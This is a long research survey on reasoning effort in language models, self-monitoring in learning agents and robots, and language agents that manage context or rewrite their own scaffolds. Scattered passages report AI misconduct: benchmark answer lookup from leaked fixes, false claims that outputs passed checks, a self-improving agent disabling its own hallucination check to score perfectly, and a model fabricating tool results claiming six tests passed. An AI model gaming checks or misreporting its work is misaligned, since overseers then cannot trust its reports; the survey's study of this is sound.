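### Do language models spend effort where it helps?

Users of commercial systems now make part of this decision. According to *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026), the main providers let users set the reasoning effort, and GPT-5 also routes each request to a faster or a more deliberate model depending on the request's complexity. The paper cites Anthropic's figures showing that Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched the best score of a smaller model, Sonnet 4.5, on a software repair test while using 76% fewer output tokens.

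Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested the effect of the effort setting by running eight recent models on the same tasks at different levels. Two of their four benchmarks contain mathematics and science questions, and the other two involve longer work in a command-line terminal or a software repository. To isolate waste, they looked at tasks that a model solved at every level, where extra effort can't improve the outcome and only adds cost. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the repository benchmark, the average cost of these tasks rose from $0.27 at the lowest reasoning level to $1.24 at the highest tested, and the number of calls to the model rose from about 15 to 28. In the most extreme case for any model, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

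Turning reasoning off sometimes raised costs. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning level, it averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 with low reasoning, and the total cost was more than four times as high with no reasoning.

Models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on terminal tasks, it solved five new ones but failed eight it had solved at high effort. This is weak evidence that longer thinking does harm, because Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per effort level. When they repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

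Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort came from looking up the answer. The repository benchmark accidentally included each project's history, which contained the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%.

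Models adjust how long they reason to a problem's difficulty to some extent. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people with open-weight reasoning models, mostly from 2025, on the same problems. On 400 visual puzzles, the models wrote more on puzzles that took people longer, though the correlations were modest (0.16 to 0.30). But the models reasoned about twice as long before wrong answers as before right ones. Part of that gap exists because hard puzzles take longer and produce more errors, so Wang also compared attempts at the same puzzle. The models' failed attempts were still longer than their successful ones, whereas people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones.

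One possible explanation is that people give up when they stop making progress, while models carry on. Wang's data are consistent with this, but they include only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the comparison is between different models, not between one model's successful and failed runs at the same puzzle. A long failed attempt also doesn't prove that the model should have stopped sooner. The robot that simulates route B twice and then takes route A gains nothing from its simulations, but its plan was still a good one. The pattern was less clear on a test of relational reasoning, partly because each model made only five to eight errors.

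A model may contain better information about when to stop reasoning than its behaviour suggests. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* that the usual way of generating text obscures this information. They designed a sampling method to recover it, and training with that method made models more accurate and more efficient on mathematics problems. If the result holds more widely, some overlong reasoning happens because an existing internal signal goes unused.

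*When2Think* (2026) reports that cutting all reasoning by the same amount saves computation on easy problems but loses accuracy on hard ones. It treats whether to reason and how much to reason as separate decisions. An agent also can't rely on difficulty alone to decide how much to think. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what characters in a story believe. More reasoning effort made no significant difference on two simpler benchmarks, and slow thinking hurt performance on complex questions.

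Sun and colleagues found that models could not reliably choose an effort level from a task's description. It worked better to start at the lowest level, check the answer, and move up only if it failed. For every model and benchmark, this matched or beat the success rate of always using the highest level, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. The saving is more informative than the success rate, because a task that fails at the lower levels still gets an attempt at the highest. The saving arises for the same reason as in the two-trial plan for route B, where the robot decided whether to run a second trial only after seeing the result of the first.

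The procedure needs a way to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and a model's own checking may not be good enough. On one terminal task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the external test on that requirement. The low-effort run passed.

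## Do machines that monitor themselves recover better from faults and damage?

Checking its own work helps an agent only if the check finds the error and the agent can do something about it. Similarly, a robot with a broken leg can recover only if it detects that something is wrong and finds a way of moving that still works. It may also help to diagnose which leg has broken and how badly.

The method in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) has separate steps for detecting a change, diagnosing it and adapting to it. The robot first checks whether its model of its own body predicts the body's current shape less accurately than it used to. If so, it looks for a change that would explain the difference, then updates the model from new observations. But if such a robot recovered well, we wouldn't know which step was responsible, or whether a simpler robot could have recovered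 without diagnosing anything. Experiments that vary one step at a time are more informative.

### The metacognitive loop

Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, proposed a general procedure called the metacognitive loop. The system detects that an expectation has failed, assesses what might be wrong, and puts a response in place. They call any change that affects performance a perturbation, whether it happens in the world or in the system itself.

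One of their examples is a driverless vehicle that kept trying to drive through a fence it couldn't detect. Another is a satellite that was commanded to turn away from Earth but not to turn back, and once it had turned away, it could no longer receive instructions. The vehicle could have detected its problem if it had expected to move forward, and the satellite if it had expected regular contact with Earth. Neither would have needed to identify the cause, because a system can ask for help or try something else once it detects that something is wrong.

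Anderson, Oates and colleagues argue in *The metacognitive loop I* (2006) that a system should mainly monitor its own performance, since the world is too large to monitor and many changes in it don't matter. They concede that this misses some opportunities. For example, if someone unlocks a dirty room that a vacuum robot has learned to avoid, the robot's performance elsewhere stays the same, so the monitor has nothing to detect.

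### Learners whose rewards change midway

Anderson and colleagues tested the loop on Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action a in each state s. After each move, the algorithm updates its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, and b ranges over the actions available in the next state s′. The agent took the action with the highest estimate 95% of the time and a random action otherwise.

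The agent moved around an eight-by-eight grid with rewards in two opposite corners. After 10,000 moves, the experimenters abruptly changed the rewards and let the agent continue for another 10,000. They tested 22 such changes, 20 times each, and scored the agent's average reward as a fraction of the best possible average.

The ordinary learner did worst after large changes. In the most severe case, rewards of 10 and −10 swapped places. The learner kept heading for the corner that now gave −10, and it had learned to avoid the corner that now gave 10. Even from a square next to that corner, it had only a 1.25% chance (0.05 × ¼) of moving there at random.

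Anderson and colleagues compared this learner with five that had a monitor. Each of the five responded after three warning signs.

| Learner | Warning signs | Response | Mean score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | Keeps learning as before | 0.530 |
| Simple | Unexpected rewards | Discards everything it has learned | 0.545 |
| Sensitive | Unexpected rewards, long waits for a reward, or a fall in average reward | Discards everything it has learned | 0.546 |
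| Steady exploration | Same as sensitive | Makes 80% of its moves at random for 2,000 moves | 0.510 |
| Decaying exploration | Same as sensitive | Starts at 80% random moves and returns to 5% over 2,000 moves | 0.526 |
| Sophisticated | Similar signs, scored for seriousness | Discards everything after a serious change, otherwise explores more for a while | 0.567 |

The simple and sensitive learners differ only in what they detect, and their average scores were almost the same. The sensitive learner reacted faster to large changes but overreacted to minor ones. In some runs it went through three or four policies, although the rewards had changed only once.

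The sensitive learner and the two exploring learners respond differently to the same warning signs, and their scores differ more. Both exploring learners did worse on average than the learner with no monitor, so detecting a change can lower performance if the response is poor. But the test was too short to show the full benefit of exploration. Over the last 2,000 moves, the steady explorer scored 0.70 and the standard learner 0.60.

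The sophisticated learner did best overall, about 7% better than the standard one. It had a crude form of diagnosis, for example rating a change from a negative to a positive reward as more serious than a small fall in a positive one. But it also waited 2,000 moves between responses to give each one time to work, so its advantage can't be attributed to diagnosis alone. It sometimes underestimated the largest changes because its old policy kept it away from the corner that had changed. In those cases, discarding everything without a diagnosis worked better.

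### A robot that works out its own shape

A learner on a grid can start again without knowing what changed, but relearning to walk by trial and error can take a damaged robot hours. Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, discuss an influential alternative that Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated in 2006. Their four-legged robot had eight motorised joints and could sense its joint angles and the tilt of its body, but it had to infer how its parts fitted together:

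1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. A search program generates 15 candidate self-models, which are simulated bodies that would have tilted in roughly the same way.
3. The program looks for a new movement on which the candidates' predictions disagree most.
4. The robot performs that movement, and the program revises the candidates to fit all the results so far. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the robot has made 16 movements, then selects the most accurate candidate.
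5. The program searches in simulation for a gait that moves this model forward, and the robot walks with it.

The third step makes the tests informative. If some candidates have a short left leg and others a long one, they predict different tilts for a movement that puts weight on that leg, so the measured tilt can rule some of them out.

Bongard's team compared this method with two baselines. In one, the robot made 16 random movements before building any models. In the other, it alternated random movements with modelling. All three methods used similar amounts of computation. The full method found the correct arrangement of parts in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for the baselines.

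The team then removed the lower part of one leg and started each method from the best model found earlier. The full method estimated the shortened leg's length with an average error of 2.2 cm, compared with 5.6 cm and 4.6 cm for the baselines. The leg's true length was 9.7 cm. Using a revised model, the robot found a new gait and could move forward again.

This isolates the quality of diagnosis, because the methods differed only in how they chose and used their test movements. It provides little evidence about detection, since modelling restarted after the damage in every case. The diagnosis was also easier than it might seem, because after the damage the program could change the sizes of the limbs but not their arrangement, so it could not represent a jammed motor. The baseline comparison measured the accuracy of the models, not how far the robot could walk with them.

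### Recovering without a diagnosis

Koos and colleagues object that this approach may spend time modelling parts of the body that don't matter for the task. A gait that works in simulation may also fail on the real robot, even if the self-model is fairly accurate. They doubt that a robot should revise its whole self-model for damage that may be temporary.

Their own method, T-Resilience, keeps the model of the undamaged body. The robot tries a few gaits both in simulation and in reality. A gait that relies on a broken leg does much worse in reality, and the robot learns from such failures to predict which other gaits will do worse than simulated. It then searches for a gait that is fast in simulation and likely to work as predicted, without identifying the broken part.

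The experiments with T-Resilience used a six-legged robot with missing legs, broken legs and failed motors. With 25 physical tests and about 20 minutes of running time, T-Resilience did substantially better than Bongard's algorithm and than two methods that adjusted the gait directly. This is good evidence that a robot can recover without a full diagnosis. The robot still has to compare its predictions with its actual performance, so the result isn't evidence against self-monitoring.

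Diagnosis may matter more after severe damage. According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), self-modelling needs a lot of data but can handle very large changes. Methods that adapt the controller directly often depend on the damaged robot still behaving much like its original simulation.

A robot can also prepare its responses in advance. *Nine Trials to Recover* (Zhang, 2026) cites Intelligent Trial-and-Error, a method in which a damaged robot searches a precomputed map of behaviours. The robot may recover quickly because the search is good or because the map already contains a suitable gait. To isolate the search, Zhang's benchmark removes the map, starts every method with the same normal gait and allows each nine trials on an unfamiliar body.

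### Robot self-models in 2025 and 2026

More recent robots can learn detailed self-models from cameras. Hu, Lin and Lipson trained a model of a four-jointed arm using images from one ordinary camera (*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). Given the joint angles, the model predicts which points in space the arm occupies. The arm used the model to follow a spiral path and to avoid obstacles at known positions.

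To simulate damage, Hu and colleagues replaced one link of the arm with a bent one. The camera images no longer matched the self-model's predictions, which signalled a fault, and retraining the model on new images brought its predictions closer to what the camera showed. They tried retraining with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images. They measured prediction error, but not how well the bent arm performed its tasks.

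Some robots can diagnose damage without special test movements. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) describes a damaged robot that records its body's motion while walking with its normal gait. A fast simulator predicts how the robot would move with various kinds of damage, and the robot uses these predictions to identify missing or failed legs. It avoids random movements because they could cause further damage. Using a simulator also saves time, because neural-network models of a whole body need retraining after damage, as *Fast and Modular Whole-Body Lagrangian Dynamics of Legged Robots with Changing Morphology* (2025) notes.

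A humanoid robot that shares a room with people or other robots also has to work out which body in the camera image is its own. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, trained a system to match a 29-jointed robot's joint readings with the body in the corresponding pose. It picked the right body more than 99.5% of the time, even beside an identical robot. GPT-5.5, given the same images and joint angles, was right 43% of the time beside a human and 62% beside another robot.

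The system learned a three-dimensional self-model from the bodies it had picked out. Using this model, the robot touched a target in 44 of 50 attempts and succeeded in 10 of 14 attempts at a harder task, reaching through a hole in a board. These results are useful for self-modelling, but they don't show that the robot could recover from a fault, because they come from an undamaged robot and a fixed external camera.

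### Choosing between two vision programs

A machine can also adjust its own parts when nothing is broken. *Crossing Boundaries* (Krause, Schermerhorn and Scheutz, 2012) describes a robot that monitors itself at three levels. Individual components choose between their own algorithms, the underlying software balances the load between computers, and a goal manager tracks the robot's plans. Passing information between levels can reveal problems earlier. For example, the camera component can report a fault to the goal manager before the robot sets off to take a photograph.

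Their experiment focused on the vision component. The robot had to find a door marked "Research Lab" in a corridor with three blue signs. It had a cheap detector that looked for patches of blue and a slower, more accurate one that recognised the sign itself. Krause and colleagues compared three set-ups:

| Set-up | Result | Average processor use |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap detector only | Stopped at the first door, which was the wrong one | 7% |
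| Accurate detector only | Drove past the right door before it could recognise the sign | 30% |
| Switching between them | Found the right door | 18% |

In the third set-up, the vision component switched to the lightweight detector if the accurate one had found nothing for ten seconds. When the lightweight detector detected blue, the component switched back and sent the goal manager a request to pause the robot.

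The experiment mainly tests the robot's response rather than its ability to diagnose a problem, because the designers already knew how each detector tended to fail and wrote the switching rules by hand. The pause also gave the third set-up an advantage. Krause and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate detector could have succeeded if the robot had driven more slowly. The reduction in processor use is therefore better evidence for self-monitoring than the success at the third door.

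### False alarms, monitoring time and faulty monitors

A monitor can lower performance by interrupting an agent that was doing well. Anderson and colleagues express this as a simple condition. Monitoring improves performance if

D × V > F × I

where D is the number of real problems detected, V is the average gain from responding to one, F is the number of false alarms and I is the average loss from each.

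False alarms can outweigh real detections even if the monitor is fairly accurate, because faults are usually rare. Suppose the vacuum robot develops a fault once in 1,000 hours and tests itself every hour. Each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and it detects a fault 90% of the time. In 1,000 hours, the robot can expect about 10 false alarms and 0.9 real detections. If each false alarm loses 5 points and each detection saves 50, the false alarms lose about 50 points and the detections save 45.

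Waiting for two alarms in a row would help. If the errors are independent, the robot would have only about 0.1 false alarms in 1,000 hours, losing 0.5 points. It would detect a fault in the first two tests 81% of the time, saving 40.5 points on average, but it would respond an hour later. The learners on the grid waited for three warning signs for a similar reason.

Monitoring also uses resources. Anderson and colleagues account for this by dividing performance by the resources used and multiplying by Q, the value of performance relative to resources. But Q is the same for both systems, so it can't affect which one scores higher. In their example, a unit of performance is worth $1.00 and a unit of resources $0.10. Monitoring doubles performance from one unit to two but raises resource use from one unit to ten. Monitoring is slightly better when the cost of resources is subtracted, at $1.00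 compared with $0.90 without it, but dividing by resources gives it a score only one-fifth as high.

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. The monitors on the grid needed almost none, while Bongard's robot ran roughly 300,000 simulations each time it modelled its damage. Hu and colleagues' model took 0.3 seconds on a desktop graphics card to work out the arm's shape for a single image. Switching also takes computation. When Krause and colleagues' robot started its accurate detector, it briefly used more processor time than it would have by running that detector continuously.

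The monitor can also be faulty. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra, 2025) found that blurred or noisy images made existing visual self-models worse at predicting a robot's shape, planning its movements and recovering from damage. A dirty lens could therefore be mistaken for a damaged arm, and retraining on the blurred images could make a correct model inaccurate. Rezvani and colleagues restored most of the lost performance by cleaning up the images while preserving the robot's outline.

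A self-model can tolerate a few mistakes in its training data about which body is the robot's own, but not many. Chen and colleagues deliberately swapped some of the labels for the robot's own body and the other body in their system's training data. With 10% of the labels wrong, the overlap between the predicted and actual body fell from 0.90 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect. With 40% wrong, it fell to 0.52.

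### Would a learner that keeps adapting do as well?

A learner that doesn't monitor itself can sometimes recover too. Anderson and colleagues say that monitoring helped but wasn't necessary on their grid, because the ordinary learner never stopped exploring and would eventually have adapted to any of the changes. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy in a world that stays the same, and a nearly optimal one if the world changes slowly.

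But constant exploration also uses up moves. Suppose a monitored agent explores only after an alarm, starting with 80% random moves and reducing this steadily to zero over 2,000 moves. It makes about 800 random moves per alarm. An agent that always makes 5% of its moves at random takes 16,000 moves to make that many. The monitored agent therefore explores less overall if its alarms, including false ones, are more than 16,000 moves apart on average. If the world changes more often than that, constant exploration may be better.

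Exploration can also be dangerous. A vacuum robot that makes one random move in twenty near a staircase will eventually fall down it. And a system that keeps learning from unusual examples may gradually lose a concept it had learned correctly. A designer may therefore prefer to freeze the agent's policy, but then the agent can't adapt to a change unless something detects the change.

Some problems also stop an agent from making any progress it could learn from. Anderson and colleagues describe a program that controls trains by following typed requests. When a user asked it to send "the Metro" to Boston, the original version could only report that it could not process the request. A version with the metacognitive loop identified the unknown word and asked what it meant. Once the user explained that it was another name for the Metroliner, the program sent the right train.

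The case for monitoring is therefore strongest when changes are rare but serious, exploration is risky, and the agent has a good response available. The grid experiment doesn't measure the benefit for an agent with a fixed policy, because all its learners kept learning.

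## How do language-model agents sense and change their own context, memory and code?

Most language-model agents have the kind of fixed policy that the grid experiment left out. The core of such an agent is a neural network whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay the same while the agent works. The network takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software called a scaffold or harness assembles the input, runs any commands it finds in the output and adds the results to the next input.

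The network keeps nothing from one call to the next. It can use a file the agent read an hour ago only if the scaffold puts the file, or notes about it, into the current input. This input is called the context, and its maximum length is the context window. A warning that the context is nearly full therefore reaches the network as text, just as a web page or a user's question does. The agent changes its memory or code by writing a command for the scaffold to carry out. Because designers build these internal channels into the software, their existence doesn't show whether a network can also report on its own internal activity.

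### Internal actions in CoALA

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common vocabulary for these channels. Its framework, CoALA, borrows its types of memory from older architectures such as Soar: working, episodic, semantic and procedural. Semantic memory stores facts about the world and the agent. In a language agent, procedural memory includes both the network's weights and the scaffold's code.

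External actions affect something outside the agent, such as a robot, a person or a website. Internal actions operate on the agent's own memories, and CoALA has three kinds:

- Retrieval reads from long-term memory into working memory.
- Reasoning uses the language model to turn the contents of working memory into new contents.
- Learning writes to long-term memory, by saving a note, retraining the network or changing the code.

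In each cycle, the agent uses retrieval and reasoning to propose and compare actions, then carries out one external action or one learning action. For example, the Reflexion agent reasons about its failed attempts and stores conclusions such as "there is no dishwasher in kitchen". The scaffold adds these to the context on later attempts, so the agent can plan to use the sink instead. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves working programs as skills and retrieves them when it needs them.

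Sumers and colleagues warn that letting an agent write to its procedural memory is much riskier than letting it save experiences or facts, because a change to its code can easily introduce bugs or "allow an agent to subvert its designers' intentions". In 2023 they knew of no language agent that rewrote its own procedures for learning or making decisions.

*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference on agent memory but objects that it applies the same rules for updating and forgetting to facts and experiences. A fact about a training method should stay until better evidence replaces it, whereas the memory that a user corrected the agent yesterday should fade unless the correction becomes a lasting habit. If everything faded at the same rate, the agent would lose good facts or keep old incidents too long.

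### One memory cycle in MemGPT

An agent with a limited context needs to know how full it is as well as what it contains. Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, provided this information by copying the way operating systems move data between a computer's main memory and its disk. With the original GPT-4, whose window held 8,192 tokens, a cycle with their example settings would go as follows:

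1. Messages build up in a queue inside the context. The scaffold also saves each one in a searchable database outside it.
2. When the context is 70% full, at about 5,700 tokens, the scaffold inserts a warning that it will soon remove messages. There is room for about 50 more short ones.
3. The model writes a command to save anything important, such as a preference the user has mentioned. It can save the text to a block of notes that stays in the context or to an archive outside it.
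4. The scaffold checks the command, runs it and returns the result. If the command fails, for example because the context has no room for the new note, the model receives the error message.
5. When the context is full, the scaffold removes about half a window of old messages and folds them into a running summary.
6. If the model later needs a removed message, it can search the database and bring the message back into the context.

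The warning is an internal sensor, and the save command is an internal actuator. The scaffold clears the queue whether or not the model responds to the warning. A model that does not respond can still recover the old messages, but only if something in its context prompts it to search for them.

Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT with questions about earlier conversations. It raised accuracy from 32.1% to 92.5% for GPT-4 and from 38.7% to 66.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the models without MemGPT received only a summary of the five earlier conversations, while MemGPT could search the full text. Each conversation had about a dozen messages, so at 50 tokens per message, all five would have totaled about 3,000 tokens and fit in GPT-4's context window. The test therefore shows that searching the original text works better than using a lossy summary, but not that an agent managing its own memory does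 better than one that can read everything.

### Budget notices and context editing

Context windows have grown since then. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*, the company's recent models accept up to a million tokens. But accuracy and recall get worse as the context grows, so a larger window solves only part of the problem.

Two of Anthropic's older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, automatically receive updates on how much context space they have left. At the start, the model gets its total budget of 200,000 tokens. After each tool call, a notice gives the number of tokens used and left, for example 35,000 used and 165,000 left. This gauge counts tokens directly and doesn't drift with age, unlike the vacuum robot's battery gauge.

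No other Claude model receives these notices. Developers can give some of the others an explicit budget through a beta feature, but Anthropic recommends compaction as the main strategy for long tasks. In compaction, the server summarises the earlier part of a conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. The server can do this without the model checking how much context it has used.

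The software can also delete material selectively. In Anthropic's *Context editing*, the server clears tool results, oldest first, once the context passes a length set by the developer. It leaves a placeholder for each result so that the model knows something is missing. Tool results are a sensible target because they take up a lot of space. In a simulated coding session published by Anthropic, the user's request takes 45 tokens and reading one source file takes 2,400.

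If the network is the decision-maker, this deletion isn't an internal actuator, because the developer sets the rule and the server applies it. It resembles the circuitry that slows an overheating chip regardless of the program's commands. The placeholder is closer to an internal sensor, since the model can respond to it by running the tool again.

Context editing automatically deletes parts of a model's context, without a decision by the model. In Anthropic's internal test of complex searches, it improved performance by 29%, or by 39% when combined with a tool for storing memories. In a separate test of 100-turn web searches, it reduced token use by 84%. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the results suggest that most of the performance improvement came from automatic deletion.

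### Agents trained to manage their own context

*ContextPilot* (2026) calls such rule-based methods passive and contrasts them with agents that choose when and how to edit their context. Researchers have trained agents to do this in several ways. According to *ACM* (2026), MEM1 is trained with reinforcement learning to write an updated summary of its state at every step, and the scaffold discards everything else. *ReFold* (2026) lists other methods, including SWE-MeM, which learns when to compress its history, what to compress and how.

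*AgentFold* (2025) trained a web-browsing agent to "fold" its history by condensing some steps individually to preserve details and merging others into a broader summary. The agent could continue for hundreds of steps. It used a 30-billion-parameter model and outperformed the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, but the two models also differed in their training, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the folding contributed.

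Simple rules are a strong alternative. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) tested observation masking, in which the scaffold keeps all of an agent's reasoning and commands but replaces older tool outputs with placeholders. This was as efficient as having a language model write summaries. Tool output can make up most of an agent's history, which helps explain the result. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, of which 1,800 are tool output, the history reaches 200,000 tokens after 100 steps. Keeping only the last ten outputs cuts it to 38,000, plus the placeholders.

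Summaries can also introduce errors. When *Agent-R1* (2025) trained a small model on school mathematics problems, keeping only recent material worked better than keeping the full history, and summaries written by a language model did poorly. The paper attributes the poor result to the quality of those summaries rather than to summarising in general.

A mistaken deletion matters less if the agent can undo it. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) compares three ways of storing an agent's past attempts at a task. Truncation drops the oldest attempts permanently. Compaction merges older attempts into a summary, so the agent can't reopen them individually. Folding keeps a short diagnosis of each attempt and lets the agent choose which to expand. Folding gives the agent the most control, but it has to judge from a few lines which attempts are worth rereading.

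### Gödel Agent: reading and rewriting a running program

An agent can manage its context well and still repeat a mistake that its scaffold causes, until someone changes the code. In *Goedel Machines*, first published in 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so later agents try a change and measure the result.

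Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, built a language-model agent with a "sensor" that reads its own code and an "executor" that changes it. They call the reading "self-awareness" but make no claim about consciousness. The agent has four basic actions: inspect its code, test its current method, update the code, and start another round of improvement. One round has the form

πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g)

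Here π is the agent's method for solving the task, I is its procedure for improving itself, r is its latest score and g is the goal. Because I appears on both sides of the equation, the agent can rewrite its improvement procedure as well as its method. It does this by replacing functions in the running program's memory.

Yin and colleagues started the agent with a simple prompt to reason step by step and gave it up to 30 rounds to improve. They compared it with Meta Agent Search, which uses a fixed procedure to design agents. All the tests in the table used GPT-3.5.

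| Test | Starting method | Gödel Agent | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 64.2 | 80.9 | 79.4 |
| Multilingual mathematics (MGSM) | 28.0 | 64.2 | 53.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4 | 70.9 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.2 | 34.9 | 34.6 |

Gödel Agent's gains over the starting method are clear in reading and mathematics, but less certain in the other two tests, where the margins of error overlap. It clearly beat Meta Agent Search only in mathematics. With no restrictions, it reached 90.6% in mathematics, mainly because it had begun calling stronger models. On a number puzzle called the Game of 24, it stopped using prompting after six failed attempts and wrote a conventional search program, which solved every puzzle.

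Changing a running program is risky. In 100 trials on the mathematics test, performance dropped temporarily in 92% of runs and ended below the starting score in 14%. Another 4% stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken its own improvement procedure. Yin and colleagues recommend running such agents in an isolated environment, or sandbox, and limiting what they may change.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

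Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, reduced the danger of a bad edit by keeping earlier versions. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and builds up an archive of descendants:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. Every agent has some chance of selection.
2. The parent examines logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes a new feature.
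3. It adds the feature to its code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, then on more if it passes.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

One useful change was to the file-editing tool. The first agent could only overwrite whole files. A descendant added a command that replaces one exact piece of text and returns an error if that text is missing or occurs more than once. Many later improvements built on this version.

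After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, had risen from 20% to 50%. Its score on 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, rose from 14% to 38%, but on the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The full benchmark gives a better estimate because choosing the best of many agents on 50 tasks partly rewards luck. The network's weights never changed, so all these gains came from the scaffold.

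Letting modified agents make further changes helped, since progress soon tapered off when the original agent made all the changes. Keeping an archive of earlier versions also helped. Without one, each change built on the latest working version, and one poor edit made later improvements harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. The improvements also worked with another model, as the scaffold evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19% to 59.5%. They transferred less consistently between benchmarks. The agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

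Later systems changed how agents are selected and what evidence guides their edits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent's potential by how well its descendants perform, according to the summary in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier systems usually based each edit on one failed attempt. Its agents can also compare their attempts at two different tasks, or compare a failure with another agent's attempt at the same task.

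Suppose a failed task depends on ten parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. An agent that picks a part at random has a one in ten chance of finding the fault. If a second failure has the same cause and involves only three of those parts, picking among those three raises the chance to one in three. But if the two failures have different causes, an agent that checks only the parts they share could miss both faults.

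Liu and colleagues raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% using an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These scores can't be compared directly with the 2025 results, because the newer model scored far higher to begin with. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists other systems, including SICA, which went from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. Differences in models and test subsets make it hard to tell which method is best.

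### Controls on self-rewriting agents

Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access, and recorded every code change. They also kept the archive and the rules for choosing parents outside the agents' control. *Hyperagents* (2026) relaxes part of this separation by combining the agent that does the tasks and the agent that writes the changes in one editable program.

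A sandbox limits damage to other systems, but it doesn't ensure that a higher score means a better agent. In a side experiment on agents that report using tools they haven't used, one variant got a perfect score by disabling the check for this fault instead of fixing it. One response is to test changes with an evaluation hidden from the agent. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after such an evaluation.

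### Finding errors without outside feedback

These systems learn about their mistakes mainly from error messages and test scores. When Yin and colleagues removed the mechanism that caught Gödel Agent's errors and passed them to the next step, the agent's mathematics score fell from 64.2% to 49.4%.

Intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews its answer with no new information, is less reliable. Reviewing can spoil right answers as well as fix wrong ones. If a model's accuracy is a, and a review fixes a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share h of its right ones, its accuracy afterwards is

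a′ = a + (1 − a)r − ah

Suppose a review fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. It raises one model's accuracy from 50% to 57.5%, but lowers another's from 90% to 87.5%, because the second model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil.

Older results are consistent with this. Yin and colleagues report GPT-3.5 results for several baselines, including Self-Refine, in which the model assesses its output and tries to correct it. Self-Refine did worse than simple step-by-step reasoning on three of the four tests, although only the drop in reading comprehension, from 64.2 to 59.2, was larger than the margins of error.

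More recent models still have this problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reviews a growing number of studies that find self-correction limited without outside feedback. One of them, by Li, found that stronger models fixed a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones, apparently because their remaining errors were harder to correct. In the formula, r falls as a rises, so reviewing becomes even less worthwhile. Another, by Kaddour and colleagues, found that agents are also overconfident on multi-step tasks.

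How a designer sets up the review may matter. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), one prompt produces an answer and another asks for a critique. The critic must not assume that the answer is right or wrong, may report only specific errors, and must not supply a new answer. This separates finding an error from correcting it, and requiring a specific error should make the critic less likely to reject a right answer. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) gives small models an easier test by showing them the correct answer and asking them to find the error in some reasoning. A model that fails this test is unlikely to find the error without the correct answer, though passing wouldn't prove that it could.

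A language model can also produce false evidence about its own work. Zhang and colleagues found that when the context was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result without calling the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, though none had run. In the context, such a report can look much like a real test result, so a model reviewing its work may accept it. The scaffold can detect the mistake because it has a separate record of the commands it ran.

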